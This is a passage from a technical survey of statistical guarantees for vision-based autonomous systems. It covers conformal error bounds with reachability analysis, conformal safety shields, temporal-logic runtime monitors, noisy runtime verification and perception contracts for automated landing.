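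The track runs from −1.2 to 0.6. One neural network estimates the car's position from a grayscale image, and a much smaller one, the controller, sets the thrust. The controller receives the true velocity because a single image doesn't show it.

### From an error bound to the states the car can reach

Reachability analysis begins with all possible starting states and computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the car could be in. Suppose the car is somewhere between −0.51 and −0.49 and the camera is off by at most 0.05. The controller could then receive any position from −0.56 to −0.44. The analysis finds every thrust the controller might output for those inputs and applies the equations to all of them, which gives the possible positions and velocities at the next step. The software, Verisig, approximates these sets in a way that can make them too large but never too small.

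The sets grow quickly if the error bound is loose. If the thrust could be anything between −1 and 1 for ten steps, the range of possible positions would widen by 0.135, ignoring the slope. When Waite and colleagues used one error bound for the whole track, the largest set was 0.94 wide, more than half the track.

### A separate bound for each part of the track

The camera network makes larger errors at some positions than at others. Waite and colleagues trained it on images with varying contrast but blurred the images during the runs, which made these differences much greater. An earlier conformal method gives each time step its own bound. They tie the bound to the car's position instead, as follows:

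1. They run the car 4,000 times for up to 90 steps, with the camera network and the controller in operation, and record the true and estimated positions. They set aside half of the runs for testing.
2. They use 500 of the other runs to decide where to cut the track into M regions.
3. In the remaining 1,500 runs, they note the largest error that each run makes in each region it enters.
4. For each region i, they compute a conformal bound η_i from these numbers, with an allowed failure probability α_i. The α_i add up to α, here 5%.

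With probability at least 1 − α_i, a new run never has an error above η_i while it is in region i. By the union bound over the regions,

P(at every step, the error is within the bound for the car's current region) ≥ 1 − α = 95%.

The number of steps doesn't appear in this calculation, because each run contributes only its largest error in a region. The number of regions does. With seven regions and equal shares, each α_i is 0.71%, so if all 1,500 runs enter a region, its bound is the 10th largest of their errors. With a single region it would be the 75th largest. Separate bounds for 90 time steps, combined by the union bound, would leave each step only 0.056%. That requires at least 1,799 calibration runs, so 1,500 would give no finite bound at all. (The earlier time-based method avoids this problem by weighting the steps and calibrating on whole runs.)

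If the errors stay within their bounds throughout a run, the car stays within the computed sets throughout. Writing x_k for the state at step k and X_k for the set computed for that step, this gives

P(x_k is in X_k at every step k) ≥ 95%.

If none of the sets touches a hazard, the car satisfies "always not *hazard*" with probability at least 95%. Any other requirement that follows from the sets holds in the same 95% of runs, so checking ten requirements does not weaken the guarantee.

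The errors within a run can depend on one another in any way. A mark that causes camera errors in twenty consecutive frames still affects only one run, whereas the taxiing analysis would have treated them as twenty independent errors. A conformal bound normally stops being valid when a car's controller uses it to choose actions, but this controller does not use the bound. A different controller would need new calibration runs, even on the same track, because it might, for example, keep the car longer in a difficult region, where there would be more chances for a large error.

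### How the genetic algorithm places the cuts

Narrower regions match the camera's errors more closely, but each additional region leaves the others a smaller share of α. To find a good compromise, the algorithm minimizes

Σ γ^t × w_i × η_i, summed over all recorded states,

where t is the step at which the state occurred, i is its region, w_i grows with the number of recorded states in that region, and γ is 0.9. Large bounds therefore cost most in places that the car visits often and early. A state at step 44 counts only about 1% as much as one at the start. Early errors matter more because they have longer to grow. If nothing corrects it, a velocity difference of 0.003 after the first step becomes a position difference of about 0.27 by step 90.

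Moving a cut past a recorded state can make the bounds jump, so gradient-based methods don't work. In Geng and colleagues' version, the genetic algorithm starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts and keeps the better half. It then refills the population by combining the cuts of two survivors and moving some cuts at random, and repeats this for 100 generations. It can also adjust the shares α_i, for instance giving a larger share to a region with a few very large errors, which lowers the bound there.

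The cuts and the bounds have to come from separate runs. If the same runs determined both, the algorithm would fit the regions to those runs' errors, and a new run would no longer be equally likely to have each rank among them.

### Smaller sets, longer computations

The table gives Geng and colleagues' mountain car results for equal shares of α, along with the time-based result with the smallest total width.

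| Error bounds | Total width of the sets | Widest set | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 0.456 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 0.168 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 0.115 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Time-based | 5.51 | 0.177 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

With seven regions, the total width is 21% smaller than with time-based bounds, but the computation takes five times as long. With two or three regions, the time-based bounds are better. Their 94.2% coverage on 2,000 test runs is slightly below the target, but within normal sampling variation.

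Waite and colleagues had reported a larger advantage, with a widest set of 0.115 against 0.225 for the time-based method. Geng and colleagues used more runs to tune the time-based method, which reduced its widest set to 0.177. The placement of the cuts also matters a lot. Seven regions of equal length gave a widest set of 0.203, hardly better than the time-based bounds in the same study.

The extra computing time comes from sets that lie across a cut. The two parts have different error bounds, so the software must track them as separate branches, which can split again at later steps. Waite and colleagues remove any branch that lies entirely inside another, which more than halves the computing time for seven regions without enlarging the sets. Geng and colleagues also merge similar branches when there are too many, which makes the sets somewhat larger.

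Waite and colleagues' set sizes are for starts between −0.51 and −0.49, but their calibration runs started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, and the 95% guarantee is an average over that wider range. Up to 5% of all runs may break the bounds, and all of those could start in the narrower range, which is the middle fifth, so the guarantee there is only 75%. They also plot the sets for the full range, to which the 95% applies. As Lindemann and colleagues explain, no method can guarantee a given coverage for every individual input without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs.

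The second vehicle is a one-tenth-scale racing car that turns a corner in a corridor. A neural network and a filter use 21 laser range readings to estimate its heading and its distance from a reference path, and the controller always steers fully left or fully right. The two kinds of bounds performed almost equally well. With region-based bounds, the sets covered a total area of 2.456 square metres, and the analysis showed that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls. With time-based bounds, the figures were 2.469 square metres and about 20 centimetres.

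The verified distance also depends on computing effort. For the same car with the same errors, Geng and colleagues could verify a distance of only 9 centimetres with at most 25 branches per step, which took 49 hours. With 300 branches, they verified 21 centimetres in 213 hours.

All of these guarantees assume that the equations of motion are exact. For the racing car, this means assuming that the tires never slip. The 5% allowance covers only perception errors.

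### A shield that acts on a set of possible states

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction at run time. Its case study is the taxiing problem again, with a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. The robot has five possible positions across the taxiway and three possible headings, which makes 15 states. At each step it chooses to go straight, left or right. In the model, it carries out its chosen action with probability 90% and each of the other two with probability 5%.

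A shield is a filter that removes dangerous actions and leaves the choice among the rest to the controller. Scarbro and colleagues first build one for a robot that always knows its state. For each state s and action a, let σ(s, a) be the probability of failing within the next few steps if the robot takes action a and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits a in s if

σ(s, a) ≤ λ.

They look five steps ahead and try values of 10%, 20% and 30% for λ.

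The real robot has only a camera. Its network outputs a set of states instead of a single state, and conformal calibration on 825 images determines how large the sets must be to contain the true state with probability at least 1 − α. The shield permits only actions it would permit in every state in the set.

Suppose the robot is on the centerline and the network can't distinguish whether it points straight ahead or to the left. Turning left is harmless in the first case but makes the robot turn too far in the second, so the shield forbids it. If the robot is instead at the far left edge and could be pointing either left or right, a right turn is the only way to avoid failure in the first case but causes failure in the second. No action is acceptable in both states, so the shield permits none and the robot is stuck.

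### What the shield guarantees at one step

The guarantee that Scarbro and colleagues aim for is

P(σ(s, a) ≤ λ) ≥ 1 − α for any action a that the shield permits,

where s is the true state. In words, a permitted action is acceptable with probability at least 1 − α, and "acceptable" means that the robot could still keep its risk of failing over the next few steps to at most λ. This assumes that it perceives its state perfectly from then on and always takes the safest action.

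They state this as a goal and do not prove it for their robot. The coverage of 1 − α applies to images like those in the calibration data, which they collected by placing the robot at random on the taxiway. A robot that drives under the shield visits some states more often than others. They suggest repeatedly running the shielded robot and recalibrating on the images it collects, but leave this to future work. Each recalibration changes the shield and therefore the images, so it isn't clear that the process would converge.

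An average over images can also hide a weakness in one state. If all 15 states are equally common and coverage is 99%, the network could miss the true state in 15% of the images of one state and in none of the images of the others. That would be most dangerous in a state at the edge of the taxiway.

### From one step to the whole run

Even if the coverage does hold at every step of a real run, the risks of the individual steps can add up, as with the beliefs in route planning. For 30 steps, the probability that all the sets contain the true state is as follows.

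| Coverage at each step | All 30 sets correct, if misses are independent | All 30 sets correct, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | no guarantee |
| 99% | 74% | at least 70% |
| 99.5% | 86% | at least 85% |

The risk λ also accumulates. Scarbro and colleagues prove that with perfect perception, the probability of failing within n′ steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^n′,

provided that the robot starts in a state with a permitted action and never gets stuck. For λ = 10% and 30 steps, this upper limit is 96%. To bring it down to 5%, λ would have to be about 0.17%.

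The limit is so high because the shield checks only that a safe enough continuation exists after each action. The robot doesn't have to follow that continuation, and at the next step it may take another risk of up to λ. Looking further ahead doesn't lower the limit. Scarbro and colleagues show this with an example in which failure is entirely avoidable, but the shield also permits an action that fails with probability λ. If the controller chooses that action at every step, the total risk equals the limit.

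### Measured safety and the cost in completed runs

Because they have no guarantee for the whole run, Scarbro and colleagues estimate overall safety with the model checker PRISM. They count how often the network outputs each set for each true state on the test images, and build a Markov decision process from these frequencies. PRISM then computes the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing the run, for runs of 1 to 30 steps. They do this for a controller that picks the most dangerous permitted action, one that picks at random and one that picks the safest.

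The model draws a new set at every step from a distribution that depends only on the true state, as the TaxiNet analysis does with single reports. It can therefore also misjudge the risk when the same error repeats. It also uses point estimates without confidence intervals, from a test set averaging only 55 images per state.

The baseline robot trusts the network's single best estimate and uses the ordinary shield. It never gets stuck, since every individual state has at least one permitted action. The results depend strongly on the coverage level. At 95%, the robot with the conformal shield gets stuck fairly rarely and completes more runs than the baseline. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets are larger and the robot is very likely to get stuck, so it completes fewer runs than the baseline. A smaller λ also removes actions. At 95% coverage, this reduces failures and makes the robot get stuck only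 slightly more often.

The failure rate alone makes the strictest shields look better than they are, because a run that ends when the robot gets stuck can't fail later. If a robot had a 10% chance of getting stuck at each step, only 4% of runs would still be in progress after 30 steps, and few could fail after that.

How serious a stuck run is depends on what happens next, which the study does not specify. An aircraft on a taxiway, for example, can usually stop and call for help.

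*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) proposes a shield that uses the network's single best estimate and an interval for each of the network's error probabilities. It compares this shield with the conformal one on the same simulated taxiing network, using 200 runs of 20 steps per setting. Even if a setting had no failures, that would show only that its failure rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

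### What the calibration data must contain

The mountain car study calibrates on 1,500 runs containing up to 135,000 images, compared with 825 images for the shielded robot. These runs provide at most 1,500 data points per region, but the resulting guarantee covers every step of a run. Calibration on single images can't show whether the misses are spread over many runs or concentrated in a few, so with 95% coverage, all 30 sets could be correct in 95% of runs or in none.

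A third option is to calibrate separately for each state, so that the coverage holds in every state regardless of how often the shielded robot visits it. For 99% coverage, this requires at least 99 images per state, or 1,485 for all 15 states, which is more than Scarbro and colleagues' calibration set contains.

| One calibration example | What the coverage applies to | What can invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
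| an image from a random position | the next image from a random position | visiting some states more often |
| an image of one particular state | the next image of that state | different images of the same state, for instance from nearer the edge |
| a whole run | every step of the next run | a new controller or shield |

Calibrating the shield on whole runs would be circular, because the size of the sets affects which actions the robot takes and therefore which images it sees. Engineers could avoid this by finalizing the shield before recording new runs with it. They could then use the share of those runs in which at least one set misses the true state to put an upper limit on the probability of a miss anywhere in a run. They could also measure directly from the same runs how often the robot fails or gets stuck.

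## Monitoring a driving specification from camera images

Calibrating on whole runs is simpler for a monitor than for a shield, because a monitor checks what a car does without influencing it. The monitor processes images as they arrive and reports whether the car has kept a rule, such as staying at least 2 metres from every pedestrian.

### How errors pass through a robustness value

As the crossing example showed, the robustness of a signal temporal logic formula is off by no more than the largest error in the measured distances. To see why, suppose the camera's estimates â_1, …, â_n are all within ε of the true values a_1, …, a_n, and let a_j be the smallest true value. Then

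min(â) ≤ â_j ≤ a_j + ε = min(a) + ε.

Exchanging the estimates and the true values gives min(a) ≤ min(â) + ε, so the two minima differ by at most ε. The same argument works for maxima, and "not" only reverses the sign. Working upwards from the predicates (inequalities such as d ≥ 2) to the whole formula φ, one operator at a time, gives

|estimated robustness of φ − true robustness of φ| ≤ ε.

The bound stays the same however long the window is and however many operators the formula has.

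Suppose the rule requires the car to have kept a distance of at least 2 metres over the last half second. At ten images a second, checking the rule requires six distances, the current one and the previous five. If the smallest estimate is 5.2 metres, the estimated margin is 3.2 metres. If all six estimates are within 2.5 metres of the true distances, the true margin is at least 0.7 metres, so the car has followed the rule.

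The guarantee requires the 2.5-metre bound to hold at all six steps in the window. If the bound holds at each step separately with 95% probability, the union bound allows a 6 × 5% = 30% chance that it fails somewhere in the window, so the verdict has a guarantee of only 70%. Restoring 95% requires a bound that holds at each step with probability 99.2%, which will usually be larger than 2.5 metres. The alternative is to calibrate on the largest error in each window, as the mountain car study did for whole runs.

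### One calibration for many rules

The rules for a car can change after its monitor has been built, for instance when the car moves to a new city. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that can check new rules without retraining. Its formulas refer only to the past, so it never has to predict what the car will do next.

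The designers choose a list of simple formulas called temporal atoms. Each atom applies "always" or "eventually" to one predicate over one recent window, for example "the front was clear throughout the last five readings". With seven predicates, five window lengths and two operators, there are 70 atoms. A neural network estimates the robustness of all 70 from the most recent images. The monitor can then evaluate any "and"/"or" combination of atoms by taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or".

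Only overestimates matter for calibration, because an underestimate cannot make an unsafe car look safe. In each calibration run, Hoxha and colleagues divide each atom's error by a scale chosen for that atom, then find the largest overestimate among the 70 atoms. Conformal prediction uses these numbers to compute the radius, which is the amount to subtract from each estimate. With probability at least 90%, all 70 reduced estimates are at or below the true values. In that case, the reduced value of every combination is also at or below its true value, because minima and maxima never rise when their inputs fall. If the reduced estimates are 2.3 for "the front was clear" and 0.6 for "the left was clear", the monitor certifies the smaller of the two, 0.6, as the margin for both together.

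Hoxha and colleagues also prove that no less informative set of outputs would work for every formula in the family. Each atom is itself a formula in the family, so any adequate set of outputs must determine every atom's value.

The family leaves out formulas with one temporal operator inside another, such as "whenever a pedestrian was near, the car had slowed within the previous second", unless the designers add them to the list as atoms. A second version, the rolling monitor, can handle these formulas. Its network estimates only the seven current predicate values, and the monitor stores them over time. This is an easier task for the network, but the radius has to cover the errors at every stored reading that a formula uses.

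In a simulated pedestrian crossing, the monitors checked a rule about the area in front. Over two readings, the rolling monitor had a radius of 0.21, compared with 0.33 for the atom monitor. Over 17 readings, the rolling monitor had the larger radius, 2.25 compared with 0.56. A baseline that used the union bound over all 17 readings had a radius of 6.68.

### The Waymo experiment

Hoxha and colleagues then used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recorded traffic scenes. Each scene lasts 8.8 seconds and has 88 steps. They trained on 50,000 scenes, calibrated on 1,066 and tested on 567. The traffic is real, but the images are not photographs. For each step they rendered a view from above, 64 by 64 pixels in size, so the experiment does not test how the monitor copes with glare or a dirty lens. (The simulated crossing did include artificial fog, compression and noise.)

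They calibrated each monitor in two ways, both with a 90% target. Each scene has 72 steps with enough history. The weaker guarantee covers one of these steps, chosen at random, in a new scene, so it would still hold if the bound failed at 7 of them in every scene. The stronger guarantee covers all 72 steps of a new scene at once.

The table shows how often the monitors certified that a rule held. The letters s, τ and h stand for three predicates that the study classes as safety-critical.

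| Rule | Steps at which it truly held | Union-bound baseline, random step | Rolling monitor, random step | Atom monitor, random step | Atom monitor, whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front clear, 5 readings | 100% | 79% | 91% | 97% | 64% |
| Front clear, 17 readings | 100% | 46% | 74% | 86% | 41% |
| s, 5 readings | 96% | 31% | 72% | 85% | 52% |
| τ, 5 readings | 62% | 0.1% | 16% | 33% | 4% |
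| h, 5 readings | 40% | 0.9% | 14% | 21% | 4% |

The measured coverage was above 90% for every rule, as the theory predicts. However, the monitors often cannot certify a car that is safe. For τ, the atom monitor certified only about half as many steps as were truly safe, and under the whole-scene guarantee it certified almost none.

For the whole-scene guarantee, the rolling monitor had a smaller radius than the atom monitor on most rules. Its radius for the front rule was 4.27 whether the window had two readings or 17. Calibration on whole scenes already covers the worst error at any step, so a longer window doesn't increase the radius.

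These results use a separate radius for each rule, recalculated from stored errors on only the atoms or readings that the rule uses. This gives tighter bounds, but each 90% guarantee covers only one rule. If an operator monitors three rules, the union bound guarantees only a 70% probability that all three bounds hold at a random step. The single radius for the whole family gives a 90% guarantee for all the rules together, but it is at least as large as each separate radius.

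### Rare violations

The most worrying result is for rule s, which cars broke at only about 4% of steps. The atom monitor certified 31.9% of those violations as safe, and the rolling monitor 10.4%.

This is consistent with the guarantee, which permits errors at up to 10% of steps. About 1.5% of the atom monitor's certifications for s were wrong, or 1.3% of all steps. Even a monitor that certified every unsafe step would be wrong at only 4% of steps. A 90% guarantee over all steps therefore gives no protection against a violation that occurs at fewer than 10% of them.

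The high rates in the first two rows are also weak evidence of how the monitor performs in dangerous situations. The front was clear at essentially every test step, so the monitor had almost no opportunity to mistakenly certify a violation as satisfying the specification. The same is true of a lane-change rule for which Hoxha and colleagues report no false certifications.

With whole-scene calibration, no certification in the test was wrong for any rule, including s, but the share of steps certified for s fell from 85% to 52%. Another option is to calibrate only on examples in which the dangerous event occurs, which limits the miss rate directly.

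### Predicates defined by reference images

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, calibrate in this way, but with a different kind of predicate. Some conditions are hard to express as a measured quantity, such as "the gripper is holding the object". In their logic, an engineer supplies one or more reference images of the condition instead. A pretrained encoder turns every image into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes tend to have similar embeddings. The predicate holds if

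distance(current embedding, nearest reference embedding) ≤ ε,

and its robustness is ε minus that distance. Here ε is a threshold that the engineer sets, and temporal operators combine the robustness values in the usual way.

In one example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and ε is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The predicate holds in the first three frames. It fails in the fourth, where the distance exceeds ε and the robot has grasped the object, so "always not grasped" is false.

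The earlier error bound compares an estimate with its true value, such as a distance in metres that a laser scanner can measure. It doesn't usefully apply to an embedding distance of 0.374, which comes directly from the encoder and has no true value. The engineer can't tell from its margin of 0.035 how far the gripper is from the object.

To choose ε, Kapoor and colleagues use calibration runs that each contain at least one frame where the condition truly holds. They find the largest embedding distance among those frames in each run, then use conformal prediction to select ε from these distances. With probability at least 90%, the monitor then detects every frame where the condition holds in a new run.

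If the condition is a hazard, this is the right guarantee. It limits the miss probability m in the earlier bound on the true hazard rate, v ≤ r / (1 − m), provided the hazards resemble those in the calibration runs.

For a goal, however, the dangerous error is a false report of success, and the calibration does not limit how often that happens. The theorem holds for any encoder, even one that gives every image the same embedding. With that encoder, all distances would be zero, and the monitor would detect every true case simply because it would report the condition in every frame.

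Something similar happened with real robot recordings. The monitor for "the gripper has released the object" found every true case, but only 16.2% of its reports were correct. The published scores imply that it reported a release in more than 99% of frames. Kapoor and colleagues explain that a gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go.

They also report that the monitor recognized the order "hold, then release" in all the test recordings. But they had selected recordings in which a release follows a grasp, so a monitor that always reports a release would also pass if it detected a grasp before the last frame of each recording.

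### What an embedding means

For a guarantee to apply to the world, the formula over embeddings must agree with the intended formula over true states. Kapoor and colleagues call this property semantic correspondence and define it as agreement on every possible run. They test it experimentally but do not prove it for any encoder. Semantic correspondence fails whenever two situations have the same embedding but the condition holds in only one of them, and no threshold can fix this.

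The embeddings matched the intended meaning better in some tasks than in others. For a simulated car that had to reach a corner, the monitor agreed with the true state in 98.6% of frames. For a robot sorting blocks, the monitor's F1 score (which combines precision and recall and is at most 1) was only 0.59. Across five real recordings with several phases, its F1 score averaged 0.81, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024.

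Using the conformal threshold instead of one chosen to maximize the F1 score raised the share of true frames detected from 83% to 93% for the simulated car's goal, but lowered it from 99.9% to 88.3% for grasping in another simulated task. These figures don't directly test the guarantee, because they are shares of frames and the guarantee concerns the share of runs with no missed frame.

### A probability computed from confidences

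Other video systems get a vision-language model's confidence that each proposition holds and calculate a probability for the whole formula. *RT-NeuS* (Liang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to answer questions about videos up to an hour long. A language model translates the question into propositions and a temporal formula. A vision-language model gives each proposition a confidence between 0 and 1 in short windows of the video, and the system builds a Markov chain from these confidences. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the chain satisfies the formula and finds a matching path, which the system uses to choose which parts of the video to examine more closely.

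Storm's calculation is exact for the chain. For the result to be calibrated on videos, the formula must truly hold in about 80% of the videos that receive a probability of 80%, and likewise for other probabilities. That requires calibrated confidences and a correct model of how errors in different windows depend on one another.

If the chain treats the windows as independent, it handles repeated errors incorrectly, as the taxiing models do. With 95% confidence that the road is clear in each of 20 windows, it computes a 36% probability of "always clear". If the only doubt is whether one dark shape, visible in all 20 windows, is a pedestrian, the correct probability is 95%.

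Liang and colleagues also speed up the system in two ways that affect the probability. First, a fast filter compares each frame with the propositions and discards frames that seem irrelevant, about 74% of them in hour-long videos. The system gives every proposition a confidence of zero in the discarded frames. They note that it cannot recover from a false rejection. For "always no pedestrian", a discarded frame that shows a pedestrian counts as certainly clear. Second, the system copies labels from one frame to later ones that look similar, so a single wrong label can repeat many times.

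None of this need matter for finding the right part of a video. On difficult questions from the LongVideoBench test, the system answered 67.1% correctly, compared with 61.9% for its predecessor, and it was 13 times faster. But accuracy and running time don't show whether the computed probabilities are calibrated. Anyone using the system to monitor driving would need evidence of calibration before treating 99% as a safety level.

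An engineer could still use an uncalibrated probability as a score. For each of 99 clips in which a car broke the rule, the engineer would compute the probability that the rule held, then use the 95th smallest value as a threshold. If a new clip of a violation is exchangeable with these, its score exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5%. But if the filter hides the violation in five or more of the 99 clips, so that they score 100%, the threshold is also 100%, and the monitor can never certify anything because no score can exceed it.

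### Verdicts that noisy labels can support

*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) develops a logic for reasoning, without probabilities, about which conclusions remain valid when some labels are wrong. The logic describes four kinds of noise in the labels that reach a monitor: lost, repeated, swapped or corrupted entries.

Given the labels so far, a monitor can conclude that a formula is certainly true, certainly false or still undecided. A verdict is trustworthy under some kind of noise if, whenever the monitor reaches it from the noisy labels, the original labels would have led to the same verdict. For "always not *hazard*", the definition gives these results:

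| Noise | "The car has broken the rule" | "No violation so far" |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated entries, or neighbors swapped | trustworthy | trustworthy |
| Lost entries | trustworthy | not trustworthy |
| Corrupted entries | not trustworthy | not trustworthy |

Swapping two labels can also change whether a rule about order appears to hold. If the light turns green just before the car enters the crossing, a swap can make it look as if the car entered on red.

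The monitor can still draw conclusions when entries are corrupted if there is a known limit ℓ on how many. Ferguson and colleagues prove that k + ℓ sightings of an event show that it happened at least k times, and that no weaker test is enough. Fewer than k sightings show only that it happened fewer than k + ℓ times.

If at most two labels in a recorded drive are corrupted, three labels that show the car entering on red prove that it did so at least once. If no labels show this, the car may still have done it twice. So if even one label could be corrupted, no recording can prove that the car never broke the rule.

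Robustness values can support that conclusion because they rest on a different assumption. In the half-second example, every estimate may be wrong by up to 2.5 metres, whereas here nearly all labels are correct but the few corrupted ones can be wrong in any way. The second assumption better fits a camera that is usually accurate to half a metre but occasionally misses a pedestrian altogether.

The limit ℓ must be estimated from data. If each of 100 labels is wrong with probability 1%, independently, at most three are wrong in 98% of drives. But a pedestrian hidden behind a van for 20 frames would cause more than three errors. Conformal prediction does not require independent errors within a drive. The engineer counts the wrong labels in each of 99 calibration drives and sets ℓ to the 95th smallest count. A new drive then has at most ℓ wrong labels with probability at least 95%.

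A second channel can also help. In one of their theorems, one channel may swap two neighboring readings and another may corrupt a single reading. If both deliver the same sequence of mutually exclusive readings, all but the last are certainly correct. A swap within the sequence would make two readings wrong, and the other channel could match only one of those errors. The last reading remains in doubt because the first channel could have swapped it with the one after it.

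## Contracts on perception: automated landing and compositional verification

The mountain car study first measured the camera's errors and then checked whether the car stayed safe with errors of that size. Engineers can also start by choosing a condition A on the perception component, such as "the estimated distance is within 1 metre of the true one". They then show two things:

1. The rest of the system is safe with any perception component that meets A.
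2. The actual perception component meets A.

Together, the two steps imply that the whole system is safe. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, a standard way to verify large systems in parts. The first step involves only the controller and the equations of motion, which engineers can write down and analyze. Only the second step involves the neural network, so engineers who retrain the network repeat only that step.

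### A contract for automated landing

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to an aircraft that lands by camera. The approach begins 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, 120 metres above the ground, and descends at 3 degrees. A neural network finds known points of the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation converts them into an estimate of the aircraft's position, heading and pitch. The perception code comes from a real prototype, but the aircraft and the images are simulated. The aircraft must fly through a sequence of boxes in the air that shrink towards the runway. If it is outside the required box at any moment, it must abort the landing.

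Let h(x, e) be the estimate that the software produces in state x and environment e, which here means the lighting. A perception contract assigns to every true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates, and it has to satisfy two conditions:

- Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x) for every state x and environment e that the contract covers.
- Correctness: the aircraft meets the requirement even if it receives an arbitrary member of M(x) at each step.

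Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder.

Like the mountain car study, the safety proof uses reachability analysis. It computes sets X_k that allow for any permitted estimate at every step k. The real aircraft starts in X_0. If it is in X_k at step k, conformance means its estimate is permitted, so the analysis has included its next move and the aircraft will be in X_(k+1). It therefore stays inside the computed sets for the whole landing, and by correctness those sets all lie inside the boxes. The contract has to cover every state the real aircraft reaches, but it can do so by covering a crude overestimate of those states.

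### Building the contract from samples

Li and colleagues draw random states and lighting conditions, run the perception software on the resulting images, and fit M(x) in two steps. First, an ordinary regression predicts the typical estimate in each state, and this prediction becomes the center of M(x). If the software tends to place a distant aircraft 5 metres too high, the center is also 5 metres too high, and the set doesn't have to be wide enough to include the true position. Quantile regression then gives the radius by fitting a curve that lies above a chosen share of the data.

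No real network conforms on every image, so they aim for a conformance rate p of at least 90%. If p̂ is the rate among n samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a gap of 1 percentage point and δ = 0.1%, this requires about 34,500 samples and a measured rate of at least 91%. The final contract had a measured rate of 92.4% on 40,000 samples.

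The inequality applies to a contract fixed before the samples were drawn. Li and colleagues fit the contract to the same samples they use to measure the conformance rate, which tends to make the measured rate slightly too high. Measuring the rate on fresh samples would avoid this. They did collect new data from 30 simulated landings, in which 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates (98.6%) conformed.

### Which lighting conditions remain

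The lighting has two parameters, the brightness of the ambient light (from 0.2 to 1.2) and the angle of the sun relative to the runway (from −0.1 to 0.6 radians). A contract for this whole range would need sets too large for a safety proof. An algorithm called DaRePC therefore narrows the range around a reference condition in which the aircraft can land, with brightness 1.0 and angle 0:

1. It learns a contract for the current range of lighting and computes the sets X_k.
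2. If every set is inside its box, it returns the contract and the range.
3. If some set is entirely outside its box, it reports a counterexample.
4. Otherwise it splits the set of starting positions, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, and returns to step 1.

For starting positions in a region 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high, DaRePC found a contract after 12 rounds. It removed much of the range with brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed an area close to the reference brightness, between 0.95 and 1.1 with the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (14 to 23 degrees), where glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find its points. It kept conditions with a brightness of 0.4 to 0.6 at the same sun angles, where the sun makes up for the weak ambient light, so a simple rule such as "land only in bright light" would have been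 wrong in both areas.

The removed conditions are those for which the proof failed, but landings under them can still succeed. Of 10 random simulations under removed lighting conditions, 8 violated the requirement. For a larger starting region, 30 metres long and 40 metres high, the algorithm reported a counterexample instead, and all 30 simulations that Li and colleagues ran from it failed.

Their second case is a drone flying through a series of gates in varying fog and light. Its position estimate also depends on earlier images. A contract on the current state can't represent that dependence directly, so they sampled along the planned route to get realistic histories. The perception was so sensitive that they lowered the target conformance to 70%. After 23 rounds, only conditions close to clear and bright remained. The drone met the requirement in all 20 simulations inside that range and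 violated it in 19 of 20 outside it.

### What the samples leave unproved

The safety proof requires every estimate to conform to the contract, but 7.6% of the samples in the landing study did not. Li and colleagues have therefore proved only that every landing in the remaining conditions would be safe if the perception software always conformed.

In the 30 simulated landings, the software was far from meeting that condition. Each landing has about 1,000 images, so a non-conformance rate of 1.4% means about 14 bad estimates per landing. After the first one, the proof no longer limits where the aircraft can be. Most bad estimates did little harm, since all 30 landings met the requirement and only one left the computed sets. But 30 successes alone show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence, and that bound does not require a contract.

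Suppose the engineers enlarged the sets M(x), the safety proof still held, and 40,000 fresh images all conformed. With 95% confidence, the non-conformance rate would then be below 0.0075%. If landings produce the same mix of images, a union bound over the 1,000 images in a landing limits the share of landings with any bad estimate to 7.5%. If the 40,000 images instead came from 40 complete landings, the limit would be almost the same, 7.2%, and would require no assumption about how the images within a landing are distributed.

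The bad estimates may also cluster in rare conditions, such as a particular kind of glare. If that glare makes up 0.01% of the sampled range, a test set of 40,000 images contains about four examples of it. Random sampling can put an upper bound on the fraction of the range where estimates are bad, but it can't show that the fraction is zero. That bound doesn't apply to conditions outside the range.

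### Correcting the estimate at run time

A perception contract gives the permitted estimates for a known true state. During a run, the system knows the estimate but not the state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract in reverse. For an estimate y, they consider

M⁻¹(y) = all states x such that y is in M(x).

If a car's camera reports that the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away, and the contract permits errors of up to 5 metres, the true distance is between 15 and 25 metres. The correction module picks the riskiest of these states, 15 metres, and gives the controller the reading that a perfect sensor would produce at that distance.

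Their theorem concerns a set of safe states that the car never leaves when its perception is perfect. It shows that the corrected car also stays in this set if the perception conforms to the contract and every command that keeps a riskier state in the set also keeps all less risky states in it. Braking meets the second condition, because braking that is hard enough for 15 metres is also hard enough for 25. The car then always has an acceptable action, unlike the shielded taxiing robot, which got stuck when its possible states required different actions.

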